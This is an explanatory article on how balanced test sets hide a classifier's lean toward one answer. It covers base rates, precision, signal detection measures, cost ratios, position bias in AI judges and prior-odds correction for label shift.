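# How balanced test sets hide a lean toward one answer that does harm at real-world base rates

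## Base rates, error rates and what a balanced test measures

Binary classification is the task of sorting cases into two groups. A spam filter separates spam from other mail, and a radiologist separates mammograms that call for a biopsy from those that do not. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do similar sorting when they answer or refuse a request, when they call a software tool or proceed without it, and when a developer uses them to judge whether a text breaks a rule. By convention, the *positive* class is the one the system is meant to find, even if its members are unwelcome, so in content moderation a harmful message is a positive case and a harmless message is a negative one.

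Developers usually estimate how well such a system works by running it on a test set, a collection of cases for which people have already decided the right answers. Many test sets have equal numbers of positives and negatives, but real traffic seldom does. This difference matters a good deal for a system with a *lean*, a tendency to favour one answer (flag, refuse, say yes) in unclear cases.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

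A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, illustrate them with a person judging whether faces are angry. Calling an angry face angry is a correct detection, and calling it not angry is a miss. Calling a non-angry face angry is a false alarm, and calling it not angry is a correct rejection. In machine learning, these outcomes are called, in the same order, true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.

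Raw counts of these outcomes depend on the size of the test, so evaluators turn them into shares.

| Quantity | Definition | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of positive cases that the system marks positive | Sensitivity, recall, hit rate |
| True negative rate (TNR) | Share of negative cases that the system marks negative | Specificity |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 1 − TNR | False-alarm rate |
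| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly positive | Positive predictive value |
| Base rate (π) | Share of cases in a population that are positive | Prevalence |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) / 2 | Average recall |

TPR looks only at positives and TNR only at negatives, so neither depends on how many of each a test contains. Precision does depend on it, because the flagged pile draws on both classes. A share π · TPR of all traffic is positive and flagged, and a share (1 − π) · FPR is negative and flagged, which gives

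precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

The denominator is the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the system flags, rightly or wrongly.

### Why test builders balance the classes

Positives are often rare, so a dataset builder who samples at random pays people to read mostly harmless text. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) puts hateful tweets at under 3% of the total, and describes a project in which personal attacks made up 0.9% of 37,000 randomly sampled comments. At that rate, collecting a thousand attacks would take more than 110,000 readings. Builders therefore go looking for positives. Some search for keywords associated with racism or sexism, and the team that found so few personal attacks then searched the comments of blocked users.

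A more recent method uses a model to do the first sorting. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a study of moderation filters that can follow each user's preferences, drew 15,000 English-language posts at random and used a Llama language model to sort them. The model labelled 12,616 posts benign and 2,384 harmful. People then labelled 1,500 posts from each group. A post from the harmful group was about five times as likely to reach the human annotators as one from the benign group, so the mix in the finished set reflects a design decision and is weak evidence of the mix on the platform.

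Balance also keeps a classifier from scoring well just by always giving the more common answer. When 95% of cases are negative, a classifier that marks everything negative is 95% accurate but finds no positives, as *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) points out. Its TPR is 0 and its TNR is 1, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

Plain accuracy is hard to compare between datasets. It equals π · TPR + (1 − π) · TNR, so the same system gets a different accuracy on every mix of cases unless its two rates are equal. Balanced accuracy avoids this by fixing both weights at one half. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it, partly for this reason, as the main measure for language models that judge other models' outputs. On a test set with equal classes, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same number.

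These are good reasons to balance a test set, but balancing takes the base rate out of the score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) raises the same problem for benchmarks that count how often a model goes along with harmful requests. A 1% failure rate in a rare category of harm affects far fewer users than a 1% failure rate in a common one. The paper tries multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse in each category by how often that category appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. These weights are coarse and are not meant to give a precise estimate of risk, but they can still change what a benchmark result means.

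### One million messages

Suppose a detector has a TPR and a TNR of 90%. It scans a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful, so π is 0.001. It catches 900 of the harmful messages and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 999,000 harmless messages, or 99,900. Only 900 of the 100,800 flagged messages are harmful, so precision is about 0.9%.

| | Balanced test | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
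| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 100 | 99,900 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | about 0.9% |

The detector is the same in both columns. Someone who reads "90% accurate" and concludes that a flagged message is 90% likely to be harmful has committed the base-rate fallacy, which here means mistaking the chance that a harmful message is flagged for the chance that a flagged message is harmful. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* (1993), the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen noticed long ago that their colleagues made this mistake, treating a diagnostic sign's sensitivity as its predictive accuracy. In later experiments, some people used base rates, but only when the experimenter supplied them, and then even irrelevant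 ones swayed their judgment.

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores*, complained that reports on clinical tests "virtually never" gave base rates. Their standard was that a test has to produce more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The detector above fails this standard because it classifies 900,000 messages correctly, whereas flagging nothing would classify 999,000 correctly. The standard does count a missed threat and a false alarm as equal errors, which few moderators would accept. A flag is also still informative, since it raises the chance that a message is harmful from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 112. That might justify using the detector to select messages for a more careful check, but it would hardly justify blocking users automatically.

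It is rare for anyone to be able to check this arithmetic in the field, because the false positives in a flagged pile are exactly the cases that the detector could not tell from real ones. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had a way round this. Their detector scanned the price of a stock-index future for the sudden jumps that follow economic announcements, and official calendars told them which jumps were real. They ran it on three sets of dates:

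- On the Federal Reserve's own meeting calendar, where every date had an announcement, every detection was real.
- On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of dates had a jobs announcement, and 91% of detections were real.
- On business days 6 to 16 of each month, about 10% of dates had an inflation announcement, and 18.3% of detections were real.

An analyst who averaged the precision from the Federal Reserve dates and the Fridays would have expected 95.5% on the remaining set. The formula gives 17.7%, which is closer to the actual precision partly because Huang and colleagues entered each set's TPR separately. That rate was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates but only about two thirds elsewhere. With the 90% figure, the formula would have given roughly 23%, still far closer than 95.5%. The detector's FPR was about 36%, which nobody could have learned from the Federal Reserve dates because they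 included no negatives.

Other things besides the base rate often change between test and use. *HateDay* (2024) compares the usual academic test sets for hate speech with random samples of real posts, and finds that the test sets largely overestimate how well detectors perform. This was partly because the real samples contained a lot of offensive language that wasn't hate speech, and detectors gave it high hate scores, which lowered precision. The million-message example assumes that TPR and TNR stay the same outside the test, but this result suggests that detectors can do worse on live traffic than the example implies.

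### Discrimination and lean

The example detector's 90% accuracy depends on two properties, which is easy to miss because the detector errs equally often on harmful and harmless messages. *Discrimination* is how well the system's scores separate positives from negatives. *Lean* is the direction in which it errs when a case is unclear. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that a single accuracy figure reflects both, for human and machine decisions.

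In signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, each case provides some amount of evidence. Positives tend to provide more than negatives, but the two ranges overlap. In the example Lynn and colleagues use, a scowl may come from anger or from hard concentration. The decision maker sets a threshold and says yes to every case above it. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also raises more false alarms, and it doesn't reduce the overlap.

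The theory has a measure for each property. With z for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a rate into a distance on a bell curve,

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR) and c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)].

Here d′ is the distance between the two classes, and c, the criterion, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The 90% detector has a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of zero. A simpler measure of lean is TPR minus TNR. It is zero when c is zero and otherwise has the opposite sign, so a system that leans toward yes has a positive lean and a negative c. Another common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A system that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

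Two models can have nearly the same balanced accuracy but need opposite corrections, and the score doesn't show which correction each one needs. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a language model calls a software tool when it should and holds off when it should not. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, even when the task required it, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it had no reason to. The two models were about equally good at telling apart the examples that required the tool and those that didn't, so on this benchmark Gemma should call it more often and Phi less often.

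For a fixed classifier, a lean has a plain meaning. The classifier computes a score and compares it with a threshold that somebody chose, and anyone with access can read the threshold and change it. A language model that replies in words has no visible threshold, so an evaluator can estimate its lean only by giving it many cases and looking for a regularity in its answers. In an assistant, the lean may show up as refusals of harmless requests, and in a model used as a judge, as a tendency to find fault or to find none. It may even be a lean toward a particular word. When Dong and colleagues rephrased their questions so that "No" meant "act", they found that in four of the 16 models they tested, the apparent caution was almost entirely a preference for answering "No".

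A model's lean depends on how the model is run as well as on its weights. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, while three models answered factual questions. Both the criterion and the AUC of the models' confidence in their own answers shifted with the temperature. (The AUC rose while the answers became less accurate, so the increase did not reflect better knowledge.) A measured lean therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and settings.

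A pilot study by Laubrock (2026), *Represented but misread*, shows why it matters which of the two properties causes the errors. Four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Under each of five prompts, every model recognised at most 16% of the AI messages, though two of the models had written them. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ordered the messages fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a different threshold would have recovered many of the AI messages it missed. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ordered them worse than chance, with an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34. A bias toward answering "human" cannot cause this, because it shifts all the ratings in the same direction without changing their order.

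Poor discrimination lowers a balanced score, but a lean toward one answer may not. When the classes are equal in size, losing a percentage point of TNR to gain one of TPR leaves the average unchanged. Among the million messages, though, that extra point of TPR catches ten more harmful messages, while the lost point of TNR adds 9,990 false flags. Where harmless cases are the rare ones, the same lean could do more good than harm.

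## Why a lean cancels out when the classes are equal

Trading a point of TNR for a point of TPR is one case of a general formula. Rearranging the expression for accuracy, π · TPR + (1 − π) · TNR, gives

accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2 + (π − ½) · (TPR − TNR).

The first term is balanced accuracy. The second is the lean, TPR − TNR, multiplied by the base rate minus one half. On a balanced test set the base rate is one half, so the second term is zero however large the lean is. With one positive in a thousand cases, the multiplier is −0.499. A lean toward yes then puts accuracy below balanced accuracy by almost half the size of the lean, and an equal lean toward no puts it above by the same amount.

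Three classifiers with a balanced accuracy of 90% show how much this can matter. The first has a TPR and a TNR of 90%. The second leans toward flagging, with a TPR of 99% and a TNR of 81%. The third leans away from flagging, with a TPR of 81% and a TNR of 99%. The bottom four rows of the table show how each would perform on a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful.

| TPR / TNR | 90 / 90 | 99 / 81 | 81 / 99 |
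|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Misses in live traffic | 100 | 10 | 190 |
| False alarms in live traffic | 99,900 | 189,810 | 9,990 |
| Precision in live traffic | 0.9% | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| Accuracy in live traffic | 90.0% | 81.0% | 99.0% |

Each classifier makes 200 errors on the balanced test. In live traffic, the 99/81 classifier flags 190,800 messages and the 81/99 classifier flags 10,800, so a team that reviews every flag would need nearly 18 times as many reviewers for the first as for the second. The first classifier would miss 180 fewer harmful messages.

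More extreme cases are possible. Neither rate can exceed 100%, so a system with a balanced accuracy of 90% can have a lean of up to 20 points in either direction. Its FPR can be anywhere from 0 to 20%, and its precision on this traffic anywhere from 100% down to 0.5%. A higher balanced accuracy narrows these ranges, but even at 99% the FPR can reach 2%, which on this traffic means almost 20,000 false alarms.

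### The flat top of the balanced score

A lean often comes from a badly placed threshold, and moving a threshold doesn't usually trade the two rates at exactly one for one. Near the midpoint between the classes, though, it comes very close. Suppose that the scores of negatives and positives follow two normal curves with unit variance, whose means lie d′ apart, and that the threshold sits a distance t to the right of the midpoint. Then

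TPR = Φ(d′/2 − t) and TNR = Φ(d′/2 + t),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. At the midpoint the two curves are equally high. A small step to the left therefore adds as much to the TPR as it takes from the TNR, and their average hardly moves. The remaining loss is of second order:

loss of balanced accuracy ≈ (d′/4) · φ(d′/2) · t²,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The lean grows roughly in proportion to t but the loss grows with its square, so a threshold half as far out has half the lean and costs a quarter as much.

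With a d′ of 2, a threshold at the midpoint gives a TPR of 84.1% and an FPR of 15.9%. Moving the threshold 0.3 to the left raises the TPR to 90.3% and the FPR to 24.2%. Balanced accuracy falls from 84.1% to 83.1%. On a test of 1,000 cases, its standard error is about 1.2 points, so an evaluator could easily attribute the drop to chance. Among the million messages, the same move catches 62 more harmful ones but adds about 83,000 false alarms, lowering accuracy by 8.3 points.

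Psychologists encountered this flatness when they paid people for correct answers to push them toward the best cutoff. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) analyzed a task that paid the same for either correct answer and in which every degree of certainty was equally common. The best policy was to choose an answer once its probability passed 50%, but someone who used any cutoff between 25% and 75% would lose no more than about 8% of the expected earnings. (Flipping a coin would lose only a third, so 8% is about a quarter of what was at stake.) They concluded that payoffs are a weak way to instruct people, because people lose so little by ignoring them. Tuning a model for balanced accuracy probably does similarly little to move its threshold toward the best value.

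Language models behave much like this when researchers shift their criterion directly. Dong and colleagues did so in five open models by *steering*, or adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations while it generates text. They measured the effect on 600 When2Call examples, half of which required a tool call. Mistral-Small-24B went from calling the tool on 37% of examples to 55%, while its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Gemma-2-9b went from 24% to 29%, and its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy moved by no more than four points in any of the five models. Steering is an imperfect test of the theory, since the researchers accepted steering strengths that changed d′ by up to 25%. Mistral's criterion moved closer to zero, which should have raised its accuracy, so the steering probably also reduced its discrimination.

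A lean lowers balanced accuracy once the threshold is far enough from the midpoint. On another tool-use benchmark, When2Tool, Mistral already caught nearly every case that needed a tool. When Dong and colleagues trained it to act more readily, it could only add false alarms, and its balanced accuracy fell by about ten points. The 99/81 classifier also loses accuracy because of its lean. If its scores follow the two normal curves, its d′ is 3.2, against 2.56 for the 90/90 classifier, and it would score 94.5% with its threshold at the midpoint, 4.5 points more than it does now.

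### The best threshold when positives are rare

The midpoint is the best place for a threshold on a balanced test, but it's rarely the best place in use. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the position that maximises accuracy at any base rate. Measured from the midpoint, it is

t* = ln((1 − π)/π) / d′.

A case exactly on the best threshold is equally likely to be positive or negative. At a distance t from the midpoint, the curve for positives is e^(d′t) times as high as the curve for negatives, so the evidence there favours "positive" by that factor. Before considering the evidence, the odds against a positive are (1 − π)/π to one. The best threshold is where these two factors are equal, and taking logarithms gives the formula. If positives are half as common as negatives, the observer should say yes only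 when the evidence for yes is at least twice as strong as the evidence for no.

The threshold has to move less when discrimination is better. At a base rate of one in a thousand, t* is 3.45 for a d′ of 2 and 1.73 for a d′ of 4. With a d′ of 2, the threshold is far beyond the average positive, which lies 1 to the right of the midpoint. Out of a million messages, this detector would catch about 7 of the 1,000 harmful ones and raise about 4 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 50.4%, barely better than guessing, yet no other threshold on these scores makes fewer errors in live traffic.

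This detector makes about 997 errors, nearly all of them missed threats, compared with 1,000 errors if it flagged nothing. Few moderation teams would want it, so choosing a threshold also requires deciding how much each kind of error matters.

### Costs that make a balanced score right

Write C_miss for the cost of a miss and C_FA for the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per case is

π · (1 − TPR) · C_miss + (1 − π) · (1 − TNR) · C_FA.

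If π · C_miss equals (1 − π) · C_FA, a lost point of TPR costs exactly as much as a lost point of TNR, and the system with the highest balanced accuracy is also the cheapest. The condition is therefore

C_miss / C_FA = (1 − π) / π.

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, derive an equivalent condition for accuracy on any rebalanced dataset. They note that standard rebalancing techniques implicitly assume this condition, and that evaluations can be badly misleading where it fails. For a test set with equal classes and a real-world base rate of one in a thousand, the condition holds only if a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm.

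The next table gives the total cost of running each classifier on the million messages, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Cost of a miss | 90 / 90 | 99 / 81 | 81 / 99 | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 189,820 | 10,180 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 109,900 | 190,810 | 28,990 | 100,000 |
| 999 | 199,800 | 199,800 | 199,800 | 999,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,099,900 | 289,810 | 1,909,990 | 10,000,000 |

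When a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, the three classifiers do equal harm overall, as their balanced scores suggest they should. Below that ratio, the classifier that leans toward passing messages does the least harm, and above it the one that leans toward flagging does. The even-handed 90/90 classifier never does less harm than both of the others, because its total is always the average of theirs. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the 90/90 classifier does slightly more harm than having no detector at all.

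So nobody can call a lean harmful, or correct, from the two rates alone. A team that would accept 10,000 false alarms to avoid one miss should prefer the 99/81 classifier, and might build such a lean in deliberately as a safety margin. The formula for the best threshold changes accordingly. In the version that Maniscalco and colleagues give for unequal rewards, which also works for costs,

t* = [ln((1 − π)/π) − ln(C_miss / C_FA)] / d′,

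so a rare class pushes the threshold up and costly misses pull it back down. At a cost ratio of 999 and a base rate of one in a thousand the two logarithms cancel, and the midpoint is the right place after all. Costs can also outweigh the base rate entirely. If positives are twice as common as negatives but a right answer on a negative earns three times as much, the observer should lean toward no.

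The same condition has a simple form for a system that outputs accurate probabilities. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give the probability at which a decision maker should start to say yes. With no cost for correct decisions, it is C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss). Putting in the cost ratio that balanced accuracy implies gives a cutoff of exactly π. In other words, maximising balanced accuracy means flagging every case that is more likely than average to be positive. In a population with one harmful message in a thousand, that includes a message with a 0.2% chance of being harmful. (This assumes that the probabilities already fit the live base rate, which after training on balanced data they usually don't without a correction.)

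Medical statisticians have argued over this for decades using Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1 and so ranks tests exactly as balanced accuracy does. William Youden, who proposed it in 1950, wrote that it treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this holds only when half of the population is ill. Where 25% are ill, one missed patient counts as much in J as three healthy people wrongly diagnosed. Where 75% are ill, one healthy person wrongly diagnosed counts as much as three missed patients. Smits finds it hard to believe that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

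Smits still accepts the index in some cases. When a disease is rare and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, a false alarm does little harm and a miss is serious, so the relative harms may be close to those that J implies. When most of the people tested are ill and a positive result leads to an invasive procedure, treating a false alarm as worse than a miss can also be reasonable. In both cases, though, the harms happen to follow the base rate, and an evaluator should check that they do.

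A comparison of two real AI judges shows what such a check involves. *Balanced Accuracy* compares them on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a rule. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B missed 36 and raised 69. Balanced accuracy is higher for A, at 81% to 75%, but plain accuracy is higher for B, at 90% to 85%. The paper treats A as the correct choice. On these responses, A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better filter if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, which many teams would accept. But if the same judges, with the same error rates, screened traffic in which one response in a thousand broke a rule, a miss would have to be more than about 360 times as bad as a false alarm for A to be the better filter.

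The paper is about a different use, however, for which its argument is stronger. Developers often use a judge to find out which of two models breaks a rule more often. If the true rates differ by some amount, the judge's flag rates will differ by that amount times TPR − FPR, which is J. All three classifiers in the first table have a J of 0.8. If one model breaks a rule in 0.1% of its responses and another in 0.3%, each classifier's flag rates will differ by 0.16 percentage points on average. The lean adds the same number of false alarms per harmless response for both models, so it almost cancels out when one flag rate is subtracted from the other.

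The lean still affects the noise in the comparison. The 99/81 classifier flags about 19% of each model's responses, and the 81/99 classifier only about 1%. Random variation in a flag rate is larger at 19% than at 1%, so the 99/81 classifier would need more than ten times as many responses to measure the gap between the models equally well. Even for comparing models, then, two classifiers with the same balanced accuracy can differ a good deal when violations are rare. Both also greatly overestimate the violation rate, giving 19.1% and 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%.

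All of these calculations treat every miss as equally serious. Lombardo and colleagues tested that assumption with simulated decisions about which customers were about to leave a company, where losing a large customer costs more than losing a small one. In most settings, an accuracy measure weighted by average costs ranked sets of decisions much as the true cost did. It became unreliable when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than roughly 60% of the revenue. Similarly, a few harmful messages may well matter far more than the rest. If so, a count of misses is of little use unless someone also looks at which messages the system missed.

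### Tests that show each pair in both orders

Many AI judges compare two answers and pick the better one. Such a judge can lean toward whichever answer it reads first. *OSCAR* (2026), which proposes a correction for this effect, describes a judge that saw each pair in both orders and chose whichever answer came first more than 99% of the time.

The accuracy formula applies here with new labels. Let q be the share of pairs in which the better answer comes first, and let F and S be the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first and second. Then

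accuracy = (F + S) / 2 + (q − ½) · (F − S).

Showing every pair in both orders sets q to one half, so the preference for the first answer cancels out, just as a lean toward flagging does on a balanced test set. *Balanced Accuracy* calls the labels in pairwise comparisons inherently balanced and therefore considers plain accuracy suitable for them. That is true of the test, but the judge may later compare pairs that come in a fixed order.

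Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time when the better answer comes first and 65% of the time when it comes second. It scores 80% on a test that shows each pair in both orders. A developer then uses it to compare a new model with an old one, always showing the old model's answer first. The new model gives the better answer in 70% of cases. The judge picks the new model in 65% of those cases and in 5% of the others, or 47% overall, so the developer concludes that the new model is slightly worse. A judge that scored 80% with no lean would have picked the new model 62% of the time.

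More data of the same kind would not help this developer. *DIAL* (2026) models a judge's preference for the first position as a separate term added to the difference in quality, and works out when the two can be told apart. They cannot be if the old model always comes first, because a preference for the first position then looks exactly like a preference for the old model. Showing the new model first in at least some pairs removes the problem.

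A small lean, like a small shift of a threshold, is hard to see in an averaged score. Let D be the judge's net preference for the first of two equally good answers, so that a judge who picks the first one 60% of the time has a D of 0.2. When most pairs are close in quality, an analysis that ignores position will estimate the judge's sensitivity to quality at about 1 − D² times its true value, according to *OSCAR*. A D of 0.2 therefore lowers the estimate by only about 4%. A D of 0.98 would leave almost nothing, and the judge that nearly always chose the first answer came 17th of 18 in such an analysis. In an order-swapped test, then, an extreme lean shows up as poor performance, but a moderate one barely lowers the score.

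An evaluator can detect the lean by comparing the judgments from the two orders before averaging them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs of answers and counted how often a judgment failed to reverse when the order did. The share was 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. These figures are upper limits on the lean, because a judgment can also fail to reverse when the judge is randomly inconsistent, or when it favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

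Order is also easier to control than a base rate. A developer can keep q at one half in everyday use by running the judge in both orders and averaging the results, although this doubles the number of calls. A moderation team cannot choose how many of the messages it receives are harmful.

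## Label shift theory and calibration under a new base rate

A moderation team can, however, correct its detector's scores for the live base rate. The correction is one line of algebra, but it relies on an assumption about how the test set differs from live traffic. It also requires the live base rate, which the team usually has to estimate from unlabelled messages.

### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

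Let x be a classifier's input, such as the text of a message or a patient's symptoms, and let y be the class it is meant to predict. *Label shift* is a change in p(y), the share of cases in each class, while p(x|y), the distribution of cases within each class, stays the same. Some papers call it prior shift or target shift. Moving from a balanced test set to live traffic is a label shift if the harmful and harmless messages in the test are each typical of their class in live traffic.

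Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, distinguish this from two other changes that can make a trained model unreliable.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x given y) | An outbreak makes a disease more common, but its symptoms are the same |
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y given x) | A wet season has more days of low pressure, but rain is as likely as before on any such day |
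| Concept shift | p(y given x) | p(x) | A platform bans insults that it used to allow |

Label shift also changes p(y|x), the chance that a case with given features is positive. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a cough. During an epidemic, a patient with a cough is more likely than usual to have pneumonia, even though pneumonia causes a cough as often as before. A model trained before the epidemic would give this patient too low a probability of pneumonia.

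Label shift is a natural assumption when the class produces the features, as Tasche (2017) also notes in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*. A disease causes symptoms, so when it spreads there are more patients, but each new patient looks much like the earlier ones. In weather forecasting, the feature helps to produce the class, because low pressure helps to cause rain. Suppose that it rains on 60% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, all year round. In summer 20% of days have low pressure, so it rains on 20% of days. In winter 60% of days have low pressure, so it rains on 40%. The chance of rain on a low-pressure day is still 60%, but adjusting it for the higher base rate would wrongly raise it to 80%. The adjustment fails because the distribution of features within each class has changed. Among rainy days, 60% have low pressure in summer, but 90% do in winter.

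Harmful messages partly fit both patterns. The intention to threaten someone leads a person to write a threatening message, so the intention produces the text. But the label in a test set usually comes from an annotator who reads the text and applies a rule, so the text also determines the label.

For a balanced test set, how the builder chose the cases may matter more than the direction of cause. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people. The researchers choose people by diagnosis, not by the measurements they take later, so the measurements within each group keep their natural distribution. A dataset builder can do the same by labelling a large random sample of live messages, keeping all the harmful ones and drawing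 an equal number of harmless ones at random. The test set then differs from live traffic only in its base rate. A builder who searches for keywords selects on the text itself, which breaks the assumption that the text within each group keeps its natural distribution.

### The prior-odds correction

The correction is easiest to derive with odds. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case is positive are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often positives than negatives look like this case:

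p(positive | x) / p(negative | x) = π / (1 − π) × p(x | positive) / p(x | negative).

Under label shift, the likelihood ratio is the same in the test and in live traffic. Write π₀ for the base rate in the data on which the scores are calibrated, and π for the live base rate. Dividing the live equation by the test equation cancels the likelihood ratio and leaves

live odds = test odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

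On balanced data π₀ is one half, so the divisor is 1 and we multiply the test odds by the live prior odds. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the prior odds are 1 to 999. A score of 0.9 then becomes odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. A message needs a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

| Score on balanced data | Probability at π = 1 in 100 | Probability at π = 1 in 1,000 |
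|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% |

For more than two classes, Saerens and colleagues adjust the model's probabilities without retraining it. They multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescale the results to sum to one.

In log-odds, the correction subtracts the same number from every score, about 6.9 when the base rate is one in a thousand. The order of the cases and the AUC stay the same, but the score at which the system should say yes changes. For the two normal curves, this gives the same best threshold as the formula in the previous section, where the 6.9 appears as the term ln((1 − π)/π).

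A team should weigh misses against false alarms after correcting the scores for the base rate. If it considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag messages with at least a 1 in 101 chance of being harmful. At a base rate of one in a thousand, this means flagging messages with a balanced score of 0.909 or more. That threshold is close to the score that looked nearly certain on the test but corresponded to a 0.9% chance of harm after the correction.

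### Why calibration on the test mix does not carry over

A score that is calibrated on a balanced test can overstate the probability of harm by a factor of about a hundred in use, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose that 90 of the 1,000 harmful messages in a balanced test and 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones score about 0.9. The score is calibrated on that test because 90% of the messages that receive it are harmful. Among a million live messages, 1,000 of them harmful, the same shares would put 90 harmful and 9,990 harmless messages at that score, so only 0.9% would be harmful. Calibration therefore depends on the mix of cases, and a calibration chart drawn from a balanced test shows little about live traffic until someone corrects the scores for the live base rate.

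The correction also enlarges small errors at the top of the scale. On balanced data, scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one percentage point, but at a base rate of one in a thousand they correspond to 9% and 50%. They are hard to distinguish with a small test. If 100 test messages score 0.999 and that score is right, the chance that all 100 are harmful is about 90%. If the right score is 0.99, the chance is still about 37%. An evaluator who found no harmless messages among them could easily accept scores that were badly wrong for live use.

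Flores and colleagues point out that a decision maker needs calibrated scores only near the cutoff, as long as every other score falls on the same side of the cutoff as the case's true probability. If the base rate is uncertain, so is the best cutoff, and the scores need to be right over a range of cutoffs. For the team with the 100-to-1 costs, a base rate somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 puts the best cutoff anywhere from 0.99 to 0.50 on the balanced scale, so the scores need to be right across about half of it.

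A hard yes or no can't be corrected in the same way, because it doesn't show how strong the evidence was. A yes from the 90/90 detector multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR, or 9, for every flagged message, which reflects only the average strength of the evidence. If the detector gave scores, the team could raise the threshold and flag only the messages with the strongest evidence.

When a classifier gives only a yes or no, its lean determines how much a yes raises the odds that the true answer is yes. A yes from the classifier with 99% sensitivity and 81% specificity multiplies those odds by about 5, and a yes from the one with 81% sensitivity and 99% specificity multiplies them by 81. The same applies to a language model that answers only in words, unless the developer can also get a usable probability or confidence rating from it.

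### Estimating the new base rate with EM

All of this assumes that the team knows π. Saerens and colleagues showed how to estimate it from the scores of unlabelled live cases. They used *expectation–maximisation* (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. The missing data here are the labels. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the base rate of the training data as the first guess.
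2. Correct the score of every live case with the odds formula, treating the current guess as the live base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

For example, the 90/90 detector could give a score of 0.9 to every message it flags and 0.1 to every other message. These scores are calibrated on balanced data. In traffic where 10% of messages are harmful, the detector flags 18%. The estimated share of harmful messages starts at 50%, falls to 24.4%, 16.2%, 13.2%, 11.7% and 11.0% in successive steps, and eventually settles at 10%. The flag rate (18%) and the average raw score (24.4%, the same as the first new estimate) are both poor estimates by themselves.

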